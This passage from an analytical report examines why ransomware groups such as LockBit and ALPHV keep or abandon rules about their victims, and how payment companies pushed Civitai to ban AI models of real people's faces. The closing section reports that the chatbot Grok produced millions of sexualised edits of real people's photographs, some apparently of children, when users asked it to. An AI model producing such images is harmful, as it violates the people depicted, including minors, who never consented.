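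A leak in May 2025 showed how LockBit handled violations. The security company Forescout analysed the database behind the group's affiliate website, which covered December 2024 to April 2025 and about 550 separate targets. Two affiliates had tried to extort money from Russian state bodies, one a construction company and the other a municipality. In the construction company's case, a LockBit administrator took over the conversation, switched to Russian, offered free decryption and suggested that the attack might be an FBI plot to ruin the group's reputation. LockBit suspended both affiliates' accounts and labelled one of the accounts "target ru".

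The free decryption programs did not work for either victim. But LockBit recorded the suspensions privately, whereas it had publicly announced the Toronto affiliate's expulsion and never carried it out.

More recently, the Nova group listed Eriell as a victim on 26 May 2026, according to Ransomware.live's *Eriell* (2026). Eriell is an oilfield services company with its headquarters in Uzbekistan and an office in Moscow. Lyons's *'Dumbass' criminal breaks the 'first rule of ransomware club'* (2026) reported that a week later Nova apologised, offered free help, promised not to publish the stolen data and said it had banned the affiliate. Nobody outside Nova has confirmed the ban. Nova has shown no such concern for healthcare organisations. *Breaking dos op exposes the Nova RaaS gang* (2025) describes its attacks on medical and educational organisations, and in 2025 Nova offered to buy access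 to the network of an American or European healthcare company with revenue of at least $500 million.

The usual explanation is that Russia and its neighbours often let ransomware groups operate as long as they attack foreigners. Recorded Future (2025) reports that senior members of some groups had relationships with Russian intelligence services or paid bribes for protection, and that Russia has recently begun to enforce the law against selected criminals. An affiliate who attacks a Russian company therefore risks losing that protection and being arrested by local police.

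Punishment for attacking a Western hospital is much less certain and comes slowly. In October 2026 an American court sentenced Artem Stryzhak, an affiliate of the Hive and Nefilim groups, to 70 months in prison. Kapko (2026), in *Prolific Hive and Nefilim ransomware affiliate sentenced to 70 months in prison*, reports that his attacks on hospitals, government bodies and law firms had ended almost five years earlier, in late 2021.

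Fear of arrest in Russia may not be the only reason for the rule. KillSec says its policy respects the origins of its main developers and partners. Its list includes Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and the Baltic states, whose police cooperate with Western police. Loyalty to people at home could explain these choices better than fear of the Russian police, although the list may simply be out of date.

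### Radiant and the Kido nurseries

In September 2025 a new group calling itself Radiant stole data on about 8,000 children and their families from Kido, a nursery chain with 18 sites around London. It published children's profiles, including photographs, and threatened at least one parent by phone to pressure the company. Kido did not pay the ransom. Reports of the demand range from just over €110,000 in heise online's *After public outrage* to £600,000 in The Guardian's *Kido nursery hackers say they have deleted stolen data* (2025).

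After a public outcry, Radiant blurred the photographs, then removed the profiles and said it had deleted everything, though nobody could verify this. One member told the BBC, "We are sorry for hurting kids." Radiant had bought access to Kido's network from another criminal, so it probably lost money on the attack.

Security researchers doubted that remorse was the main reason. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity expert, told the BBC that the gang seemed shocked by the attention and wanted to protect its brand. Rebecca Taylor of Sophos called the deletion "damage control" and said that stealing children's data had damaged Radiant's credibility among criminals. A ransomware group needs victims to believe its promises, and it needs other criminals to sell it access. Disapproval from other criminals can therefore cost it money even if the police never find it.

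The timing and scope of the retreat fit this explanation. Radiant gave up one set of data, and its redesigned website still had a search bar for finding future victims. Some members may also have felt ashamed, but they had chosen to publish the children's profiles and apologised only after the public reacted.

On 7 October 2025 the Metropolitan Police arrested two 17-year-olds in Hertfordshire on suspicion of computer misuse and blackmail over the attack. The police had begun investigating before Radiant withdrew, so removing the data did not end the risk of prosecution. If the suspects were involved, British police could easily arrest them, unlike most members of the Russian-speaking groups. In that case, bad publicity would have been much more dangerous for Radiant than for LockBit.

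### Worthless promises and real fears

Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst at Recorded Future, has called groups' claims to avoid particular sectors "completely worthless" because the groups will attack any profitable target. Hospital managers would be wise to agree. The Toronto case shows that even a public apology and an announced expulsion can be empty, and the rise in attacks on healthcare gives no reason to think the promises protect the sector as a whole.

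Even a broken promise may show what a group fears. SC Media observes that groups usually announce limits after a high-profile attack threatens to draw a police response, as DarkSide and REvil did in May 2021. Phipps and Nurse think the rules may serve to reduce attention from police and governments rather than to impress other criminals. Liska, discussing the Eriell apology, told The Register that the ban on attacking former Soviet states was "still very much in effect in 2026". This supports a distinction between rules that groups enforce because breaking them would likely bring punishment and rules they only announce because an announcement is enough to calm people down.

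The promises also help criminals excuse themselves. According to Phipps and Nurse, Connolly and colleagues applied neutralisation theory to ransomware groups in a 2023 study and found that the groups denied that their targets were real victims, denied causing harm, and claimed that their conduct was acceptable compared with what others do. A pledge to spare hospitals supports the last excuse by letting a group present itself as better than its rivals. "We don't play with people's lives," the group SunCrypt declared. KillSec denies that its targets are real victims by arguing that any organisation with computers is responsible for its own network security. LockBit's leader denies causing harm by calling the business "post-payment penetration testing", as if victims had hired it to test their security.

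LockBit's decision to allow attacks on hospitals fits the idea that its old rule came from fear of the consequences. In May 2024 Western governments named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and sanctioned him, and the United States unsealed an indictment against him. Khoroshev then had little more to lose in the West by permitting attacks on hospitals, while an attack on a Russian company could still get him arrested at home. LockBit may also have loosened its rules to compete for affiliates, since the National Crime Agency had counted 194 before the police operation and only 69 active ones three months later. The 5.0 terms also make affiliates legally responsible for their choice of victim, according to Proven Data's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware*, much as booter operators tried to make their customers responsible for attacks.

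## ALPHV: rules withdrawn after police action

LockBit allowed attacks on any hospital more than a year after police had taken over its systems. ALPHV, a rival group also known as BlackCat, did so on the day the US government announced an operation against it. American agencies soon linked ALPHV's rule change to a run of attacks on healthcare, which raises the possibility that police action can make a group's behaviour worse.

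### The seizure and the reply

By late 2023 ALPHV had attacked more than 1,000 victims, and the Justice Department ranked it second in the world among ransomware services. The Hacker News' *FBI Takes Down BlackCat Ransomware, Releases Free Decryption Tool* cites court documents showing that an FBI informant acted as an affiliate and so gained access to the website where the group managed its victims. The FBI obtained about 900 pairs of encryption keys, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Feds Sound Alarm as ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Group Targets Healthcare*, and used them to develop a decryption tool.

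On 19 December 2023 the FBI put a seizure notice on ALPHV's leak site, and the Justice Department announced the operation. Within hours ALPHV said it had taken the site back. It had also moved to a newer site that the police had not seized. *AlphV reacts to law enforcement action by allowing affiliates to attack hospitals* (Dissent, 2023) reproduced the group's reply. ALPHV was "removing ALL the rules except one", so affiliates could now attack "hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything and anywhere". The remaining rule protected the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries that includes Russia. Every affiliate would keep 90 per cent of each ransom.

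ALPHV exaggerated some of this. It claimed that the FBI had keys for at most 400 companies and that more than 3,000 others would now never receive theirs, but the Justice Department had counted only a little over 1,000 victims and was offering help to more than 500 of them.

One affiliate added threats of his own, including harassment of executives' young children, and said he would no longer remove patients' data before leaking stolen files. If he had really been removing it, at least some of ALPHV's restraint had been genuine.

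### Change Healthcare and the group's disappearance

On 27 February 2024 the FBI, CISA and HHS updated *#StopRansomware* (2023), their warning about ALPHV. The group had leaked data from nearly 70 victims since mid-December, and healthcare was the most common sector among them. The agencies thought the number of healthcare victims was "likely" a response to the administrator's post.

By then an ALPHV affiliate had attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that supplies payment software to pharmacies and other healthcare providers. The attack disrupted prescription services across the country for weeks. Krebs on Security (2024) found indications that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. The affiliate complained that ALPHV had kept the whole sum, and said he still had the data that was supposed to be destroyed in return.

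ALPHV then closed. Phipps and Nurse describe an exit scam in which the core group suspended the affiliate's account, put a fake copy of the December seizure notice on its website and blamed "the feds". At the advertised rate, the core group's share of $22 million would have been $2.2 million. By keeping everything, it gained another $19.8 million but made it very hard to recruit affiliates under the same name again.

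The attack on Change Healthcare is weak evidence of retaliation. The company is not a hospital, so the old rule may not have protected it, and a possible ransom of $22 million was enough of a motive without the administrator's encouragement. The affiliate also continued without ALPHV, moving to another group, RansomHub, according to Intel 471's *How ransomware may trend in 2025*.

### Did the seizure cause the attacks on hospitals?

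ALPHV's affiliates attacked healthcare throughout the period when hospitals were supposedly off limits. A year before the seizure, the US health department's cybersecurity centre warned that the group had already targeted the sector (HC3, 2022). In mid-2023 ALPHV claimed to have stolen seven terabytes of data from Barts Health, one of England's largest hospital trusts. *BlackCat threatens to leak data from Morrison Community Hospital* (Dissent, 2023) reported that the group threatened to phone the hospital's patients two months before the seizure.

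Healthcare's share of ALPHV's victims was also rising before the police acted. *News reaction* (2023), by the security company Fox-IT, reports 8 healthcare organisations among 215 victims in 2022 (4 per cent) and 21 among 209 in the first half of 2023 (10 per cent). Across all ransomware groups, the figure for 2023 was about 9 per cent, calculated from the totals in *Ransomware Attacks Surge in 2023; Attacks on Healthcare Sector Nearly Double* (2024), a US intelligence review by ODNI. By then, despite its rule, ALPHV was listing healthcare victims about as often as ransomware groups in general.

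The agencies did not publish healthcare's share of victims after the seizure. At the earlier rate of 10 per cent, about seven of the nearly 70 victims would have come from healthcare. The real number was probably higher, since healthcare was the most common sector. Even if its share were as high as 40 per cent, that would be only about 21 more organisations than at the earlier rate. These figures leave out victims who paid quickly and never appeared on the leak site.

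The change looks smaller in other data. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues found in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that critical sectors, including healthcare, made up 50.5 per cent of ALPHV's victims before the seizure and 58.1 per cent of the 64 afterwards. The difference is about five victims and could easily be chance. If affiliates had abandoned ordinary businesses for hospitals, the share should have risen much more. Either the increase in healthcare attacks was modest or hospitals largely replaced other critical targets.

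The group's membership may have changed too. SC Media reports that Qilin, a competing group, began listing more victims after the action against ALPHV, and suggests that affiliates were moving to new groups. Affiliates who worried most about the police had the most reason to leave ALPHV, so those who stayed may have been more reckless. ALPHV's mix of victims could then have changed even if no affiliate changed targets. Qilin openly attacked medical institutions, so any move there would have done little to protect hospitals.

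The administrator's post probably still had some effect. In TechTarget's *Alphv/BlackCat attacking hospitals following FBI takedown*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Secureworks said that the attacks were likely a response to the post, and that hospitals are easier to break into and to pressure than other critical infrastructure. That would explain why the agencies reported that attacks were concentrated in healthcare and not in nuclear power, although ALPHV had allowed attacks on both. But the permission added to a rise that had begun at least a year earlier, and nobody has measured by how much.

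### Why one rule survived

The simple model of an operator's choice explains why ALPHV kept its rule against attacking Russian companies. Once the FBI had broken into its systems, the core group could expect American investigators to pursue it whether or not its affiliates attacked another hospital. But attacking a Russian company still carried an extra penalty, the loss of Russian tolerance.

The seizure also reduced the group's expected future earnings. In the earlier example of a hospital that would pay $1 million, an attack carried a 3 per cent chance of losing the core group $10 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $300,000. The core group's tenth of the ransom would be $100,000, so it would do better to forbid the attack. If a damaged reputation cuts its future earnings to $1 million, the expected loss falls to $30,000, and it does better to allow the attack.

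The post also gives revenge as a motive. ALPHV wrote that it was changing the rules "because of their actions", meaning the FBI's. Phipps and Nurse think the group wanted to punish the police and make itself more attractive to affiliates. ALPHV may also have meant the threat to deter governments from further operations. These motives are compatible with the model, since a group seeking revenge gives up little by dropping a rule that has lost most of its value to it.

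A moral explanation for the old rule is much harder to defend. If the operators had thought it wrong to endanger patients, the FBI's seizure of their website would have given them no reason to change their minds. Some criminals did seem to think it wrong, or at least to dislike the attention. Pilling saw members of underground forums object when others tried to sell access to hospitals.

### LockBit after its takedown

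Two months after the action against ALPHV, police from several countries took over LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. They seized 34 servers and 1,000 decryption keys and arrested two affiliates. LockBit had a new leak site within five days, and its leader announced that he would attack "the .gov sector more often and more". SC Media's *LockBit returns after takedown with new extortion threats* reports that he thought such attacks would force the FBI to reveal weaknesses in his systems, which he could then fix. He also advertised for people who could sell him access to government, educational and non-profit websites.

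There is little sign that he carried out the threat on any scale. Meurs and colleagues recorded 19 victims in the two weeks after the operation. Nine were in critical sectors, about the same proportion as before. The American share rose from 36 to 63 per cent, which could be retaliation, but police later found that LockBit had padded its list with organisations it had already extorted. LockBit also claimed to have broken into the US Federal Reserve, but the actual victim was a commercial bank, Evolve Bank & Trust.

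For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (2025), Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues followed the group for longer, checking its leak site every six hours for 532 days, until December 2024. Listings of new and recycled victims surged on 10 May 2024, three days after Western governments named LockBit's leader. They levelled off after arrests in August and fell sharply after more arrests in October.

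The same study found a few cases that look like retaliation against victims. Before the operation, LockBit had put a price on the stolen data of 83 organisations. It later relisted six of them without a price, probably giving the data away. The other 77 did not reappear, so the operation seems to have ended the extortion of most of these organisations, at least in public.

The number of victims a group claims can be a poor guide to its condition. LockBit accounted for 19 per cent of claimed attacks in the United States in 2023 and 16 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to ODNI's *Worldwide Ransomware Attacks as of June 2024 Consistent With Previous Year* (2024). But its revenue fell by almost 80 per cent, according to an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025). A group can easily keep adding names to a leak site even when victims no longer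 believe its promises enough to pay a ransom.

Police used LockBit's seized site to publish information about the group, and Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* notes that this cast doubt on its promise to delete data after payment. Pa Pa and colleagues found that victims who seem to have paid before the police operation often did so more than ten days before the deadline. Nearly all of those who seem to have paid after it waited until the last five days.

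*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, uses the LockBit database that leaked in May 2025 to estimate how many victims paid. In the leaked data, 18 of 156 targeted companies paid, or 11.5 per cent, compared with 54 per cent at LockBit's peak, according to British police. The two figures may define a victim differently. Counting only the 118 victims the researchers could confirm, the later rate is 15 per cent, which is still a steep fall. LockBit's leader dismissed the database as an insignificant part of his business, but he had an obvious interest in doing so.

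Unlike ALPHV, LockBit did not drop its rules about hospitals at once. This may be partly because its leader wanted to rebuild the brand and launched a new version in December 2024, while ALPHV's core group abandoned its name within three months. By the time LockBit dropped the rules, it had much less reputation left to protect.

### Weighing the takedown against its side effects

By the time the Justice Department announced the seizure of ALPHV's systems, the FBI had helped dozens of victims restore their files with a decryption tool, which saved them from ransom demands of about $68 million. The department said the tool had allowed health and emergency services to come back online.

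If police had left ALPHV alone so that it would keep its rules, the group would still have had victims. In the first half of 2023 it listed about 35 organisations a month, including three or four in healthcare. After the seizure it listed about 25 a month until it closed in early March. Other groups would also have learned from such restraint that threatening hospitals protects them from the police.

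Retaliation is a more serious problem when a group survives the operation. Meurs and colleagues examined 17 interventions against groups that were still active. Seven groups stopped, eight continued and two took a new name. Four of the groups had members arrested and lost their leak sites in the same operation. Three of those stopped and LockBit did not, but four cases are too few to show that arrests make groups stop. ALPHV lost its site and its keys, but the police announced no arrests, so the people who wrote its rules could still change them.

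There is limited evidence on how groups that survive police action choose their victims. Meurs and colleagues found no significant change in the share of large companies, American victims or critical sectors, only a fall in the share of technology companies. Their victim counts also exaggerate the decline in attacks, because they compare about two years of ALPHV's activity before police action with 11 weeks afterwards, and all of LockBit's earlier activity under version 3.0 with two weeks afterwards. In later doctoral research, which Computer Weekly reported in 2025, Meurs concluded that groups that persist after police action usually attack fewer and less prominent victims. On that evidence, ALPHV's apparent turn towards hospitals was unusual.

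## Civitai: new bans under pressure from payment companies

ALPHV dropped its rules after the FBI broke into its systems, whereas Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, tightened its rules under pressure. It adopted a round of bans in April 2025 to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor left a month later anyway, and Civitai added more bans that same week.

### Models of real people's faces

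Justin Maier founded Civitai in 2022. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has backed it. LA Weekly reports that the site had 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024. People can download models from the site and run them at home, or spend Buzz, a currency Civitai sells, to generate images on the site.

Many of the files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that teach a general image model something new, such as a drawing style, a pose or one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as celebrities, most of them LoRAs, with almost 15 million downloads in total. The celebrity label was used loosely, since one of the people had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Another survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), counted 33,804 add-ons that reproduced the likeness of real people, or 15 per cent of the Civitai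 files it examined.

Civitai always prohibited pornography of real people made without their consent, but it allowed models of real people and models of specific sexual acts. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes how people downloaded both kinds, combined them on their own computers and posted the results on Telegram and porn sites. Civitai's rule covered its own pages, but this abuse took place elsewhere.

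Users could also offer Buzz as a bounty for a file they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 323 bounties for deepfakes of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 asked for adult material, but Civitai could hardly know how buyers used the files they got from the others.

Civitai had already tightened its rules once after trouble with a supplier, OctoML. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Civitai users were making images that might count as child pornography on OctoML's service. OctoML first filtered out explicit images and then ended the relationship. Around the same time, Civitai began blocking nude images of certain celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

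### From the card networks to the website

To accept cards, a website needs a payment processor, a company that connects it to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks set rules for processors, which set rules for the websites they serve. A processor earns little from any one sale, so it has little to gain by risking trouble with Visa. Stripe's standard fee in 2023 was 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, or 59 cents on a $10 purchase, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

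The card networks come under pressure too. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the pornography site Pornhub in 2020. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about sellers of nonconsensual deepfakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the attorneys general's demand that the companies not only act on complaints but also search for such sellers and remove them.

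Outsiders cannot tell which payment company demanded which restrictions. Tensor.Art, a rival site, blamed "credit card organizations", but Civitai blamed processors, so the card networks' role in Civitai's case is an inference from how the industry works.

The processor's threat covered the whole business, partly because of how Civitai sold its services. Customers bought Buzz before deciding what to generate, so the processor couldn't block payments for pornography alone. It could only keep the account or close it. In the simple model of an operator's choice, Civitai stood to lose all its card sales, even if few of them paid for images the processor objected to.

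### The bans of April and May 2025

Civitai (2025) wrote in an October 2025 post that the pressure began in January, when payment processors told it to remove all adult content or lose their services, and that better moderation would not be enough.

Civitai tried to satisfy payment companies with partial restrictions. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving diapers or bodily excretions. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money from it. According to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's own account of its moderation that year, new software let staff enforce the added categories within hours.

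The processor left despite the April bans. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor withdrew a day early without warning. Users asked why Civitai didn't undo the bans, since they had failed. Civitai replied in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that specialist processors had required the bans before they would begin talks, and that reversing them would "immediately close the door to future credit card options".

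On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people, whether celebrities or private individuals. The ban covered innocent pictures as well as explicit ones, including fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played the character. Civitai said its talks with payment partners depended on the change, which it had to complete that week.

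The announcement also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The payment companies' demand explains the ban better, because the American law deals with intimate images, while Civitai also removed harmless pictures of film stars, and the payment partners set the deadline. The new law may have been one reason those partners wanted the ban.

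Civitai's ban on likeness content had little to do with principle. The company told users that it had often spoken of the value of such content and hoped that consent checks would eventually allow some of it to return.

Maiberg searched the site and confirmed that Civitai had removed the models. Members of a project to archive them complained that many thousands had disappeared before anyone could copy them. By November Civitai was running software to detect celebrities and other known people. Maiberg pointed out that automated systems would not recognise people who aren't famous, so the ban probably protected celebrities better than private individuals, such as a user's classmate or former girlfriend.

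### Which bans outlasted the card payments

Civitai had no ordinary card payments for almost five months. It tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Civitai still refused to give up adult content, as the model would predict for a use that brings in much of a site's business.

Civitai kept its bans after its payment processor left, when a company that had adopted them only to keep that processor could have lifted them. It was still looking for a replacement, however, so it was still under pressure from payment companies.

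In October 2025 Civitai split its site in two so that it could accept cards and still host pornography. Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, became a separate site without adult content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. The original site kept its adult content but did not accept cards. Civitai also divided its currency, Buzz, by colour. Customers bought green Buzz on Civitai Green, while adult images on the original site required yellow Buzz. The blue Buzz that users earned for free could no longer pay for adult images.

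Because of the colours, Stripe could now tell that a card payment for green Buzz was not for pornography. The adult site took no card payments, so an objection to adult images no longer had to put all card sales at risk.

Civitai presented the split as defiance, saying it would "stop asking" for permission, but adult content is no longer on its main site. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, reports that Civitai moved this content to a separate site with a .red address in April 2026 and that the separate site accepts only cryptocurrency. The weekly notices in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) confirm that there are two sites and that the main one blocks adult images.

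The other bans appear to have remained in place on both sites. In *Monet*, a study of image models built for harmful purposes, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the published policies of seven model-sharing sites. Civitai's policies still restricted likenesses of real people, coercive or illegal sexual acts, and some fetish content. In October 2026 Civitai updated the terms of both sites to explicitly prohibit violence against minors. Its release notes from October and November don't mention the return of likeness models or the consent checks it had promised 18 months earlier.

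Civitai has met the payment companies' largest demand, an end to adult content, only on the site where it takes cards. The narrower bans cost it less and apply on both sites. This doesn't show that Civitai keeps them out of conscience, because it runs both sites and Stripe could drop the one without adult content over what appears on the other. New laws against deepfakes are another reason to keep the likeness ban, and some of the other bans may remain through inertia.

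Other suppliers also limit what Civitai can offer. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator. The .red site now marks models whose licences don't allow adult images.

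Civitai reacted differently to a demand from a single government, blocking visitors from the United Kingdom on 24 July 2025. In a notice reproduced in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it blamed the Online Safety Act, which it said required biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Leaving one country was presumably cheaper than meeting those requirements. Civitai couldn't avoid the card networks in the same way, because its customers used them everywhere.

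### Tensor.Art and Hugging Face

After the May ban, many users moved their models to Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing them from Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and on content showing real celebrities, and disabled the import tool. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) quotes Tensor.Art as saying that the controversy over real people on Civitai had affected it through the import tool, and that card organisations and regulators had left it no choice. Users who had moved to a similar business were still affected by pressure from card companies.

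Tensor.Art promised to look for ways to restore the hidden content. Its restriction on likenesses seems to have lasted, because Wang and colleagues found one in its policy in 2026. The evidence on pornography is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no restriction on sexual content in that policy, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of video models, excluded Tensor.Art from a count of suspect models because the service moderated actively.

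Hugging Face was a more useful alternative host. Volunteers had begun organising on Discord in early May to save Civitai's models, and they uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face (described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent, but enforcement depends on user reports.

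Hugging Face was slow to act even after the press had reported on the models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. It also found a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on the site for almost five months, so its upload predated Civitai's ban. Hugging Face already had a problem before the volunteers arrived. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some models that broke its policy remained available even after it had removed others.

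In 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found similar tools aimed at senior American politicians. The European non-profit AI Forensics also found the site's safeguards lax, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. On 30 July the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to explain by 20 August how people could report tools used to make intimate images of them. Hugging Face is probably less exposed to pressure from card companies than Civitai, which depended on selling Buzz to individuals.

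An archive site that publishes no content policy preserved more of Civitai's models. Wang and colleagues found a surge of copies on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first new rules. They suggest that the rules influenced where developers put their models, but so many copies in a single day look more like bulk archiving. The researchers traced 3,820 of the archived files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts. Four-fifths of the collections holding these files had a blank description or none, which gave users little to report. In May 2026, 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai were still available through the archive.

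Civitai's rules barely affected the number of new harmful models on its own site, which fell from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. A large drop was unlikely because Wang and colleagues' definition of harm includes ordinary sexual content, which Civitai mostly continued to allow.

The gap between the counts is much wider for models of real people. The surveys made before the ban each found about 34,000 on Civitai alone, whereas Wang and colleagues found 935 across eight sites in 2026. Some of this difference, perhaps most of it, comes from their method. They searched for ten keywords on each subject, counted only models whose descriptions openly advertised the purpose, and call their totals a lower bound. Openly advertised models are therefore still available a year after the bans, but this count can't be used to estimate how many have disappeared.

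None of these studies counts the fake images people make. Maiberg expected the ban to slow abusers only briefly, because they could upload the models elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when some people get round them. They point to Stable Diffusion 2, whose maker filtered adult images out of the training data. Civitai hosted 186 adult variants of it, compared with 37,075 of the previous version. Users could still choose the older version, so the comparison shows only that most people take the easier option. Even so, after May 2025 people could no longer expect to find or share a model of a neighbour's face openly on the most popular site.

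### The objection to payment companies as censors

Supporters of payment pressure can argue that little else had worked. Maiberg, who had reported on Civitai since 2023, judged that its policies against nonconsensual pornography had done little to make the site less important to the people making such images. The likeness ban had an immediate effect, and one prolific maker complained on Telegram that "The removal of those models really affect me." Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at Berkeley, had asked two years earlier why card companies and other infrastructure firms supported and profited from these services.

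Civitai objected that the payment companies were punishing legal, moderated content. It said that even processors specialising in high-risk businesses had turned it away, and that creative work should not depend on payment companies' "risk assessment departments". Artists who had drawn film characters lost their work, as did people who had made tools for abuse.

Sex workers had similar complaints long before Civitai did. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses the coalition surveyed had reported being banned by Stripe. He said such bans push performers towards payment services that take much larger cuts. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers.

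Stabile complained in 2023 that Stripe refused to serve consenting performers while it processed payments for Civitai, where people shared models built from performers' images. Stripe's published rules excluded pornography, but it evidently did not apply them to Civitai. A payment company can therefore be too strict with lawful work while being too lax about abuse.

Civitai's April 2025 bans had the same fault. The site prohibited fetish content involving invented characters outright, but only stopped payments for models of real people, whom users could harm. A rule designed to protect victims would have started with real people. The payment companies had good reason to avoid scandal, but that protects victims only when the companies' interests coincide with theirs.

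Payment companies also don't have to justify their decisions as a court or regulator would. The processor that left Civitai a day early gave no warning, and Civitai described no way to appeal. Civitai's users can contest the removal of a model through a form on the site and argue that Civitai misapplied a rule, but a payment company that wanted the rule doesn't have to respond to them.

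## Grok: image limits added after regulators intervened

Payment companies pushed Civitai into banning models of real people's faces, but the pressure on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came mostly from governments. In the last days of 2025 people began using Grok to undress other people in photographs posted on X, Musk's social network. In January 2026 X and xAI restricted the image tools twice in five days, and some of the restrictions applied only in countries where the images were illegal.

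### A chatbot marketed as less restricted

xAI launched Grok in 2023 and advertised that it would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* connects this light moderation to Musk's dislike of what he calls "woke" orthodoxy in the technology industry. Grok's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy" mode that could turn AI-generated images into sexualised clips. Virginia argues that most large AI developers designed their products so that nobody could make sexualised images with them, because such tools lead to images made without consent.

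xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted when the scandal began, but xAI had few people to enforce it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents according to which the safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using Grok.

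xAI also had a warning. In August 2025, 15 groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked officials to investigate Grok Imagine, which an xAI employee had said could "do nudity". Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) explains that the tool was then in a separate app, which made it harder to use photographs of real people. Four months later X offered image editing inside the social network, where other people's photographs were a click away. Consumer groups cannot fine or block a company, and their warning seems to have changed nothing.

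### Counting the images

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that altered photographs on written request. Users could tag Grok's account under a stranger's picture, and Grok posted the altered version in public. Many asked it to undress women. At the peak, people did this thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), and the victims ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister.

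The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. That implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images, of which an estimated 23,000 appeared to show children. A more conservative review by the New York Times (2026) found that at least 41 per cent of posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it covers nine days and leaves out men and children.

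The estimate for children depends on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Mistakes about age could add to the error, since neither software nor a human reviewer can be sure how old someone in a picture is. Both totals also count sexualised images rather than victims, and some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. But even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

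X and xAI were also reporting more suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the American hotline for such reports. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) gives their combined total as 116,850 reports in December and 220,234 in January. Closer checking may explain part of the rise. Of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since the start of 2025, fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

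Musk first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). Journalists who asked about the problem received the reply "legacy media lies".

### Two rounds of restrictions

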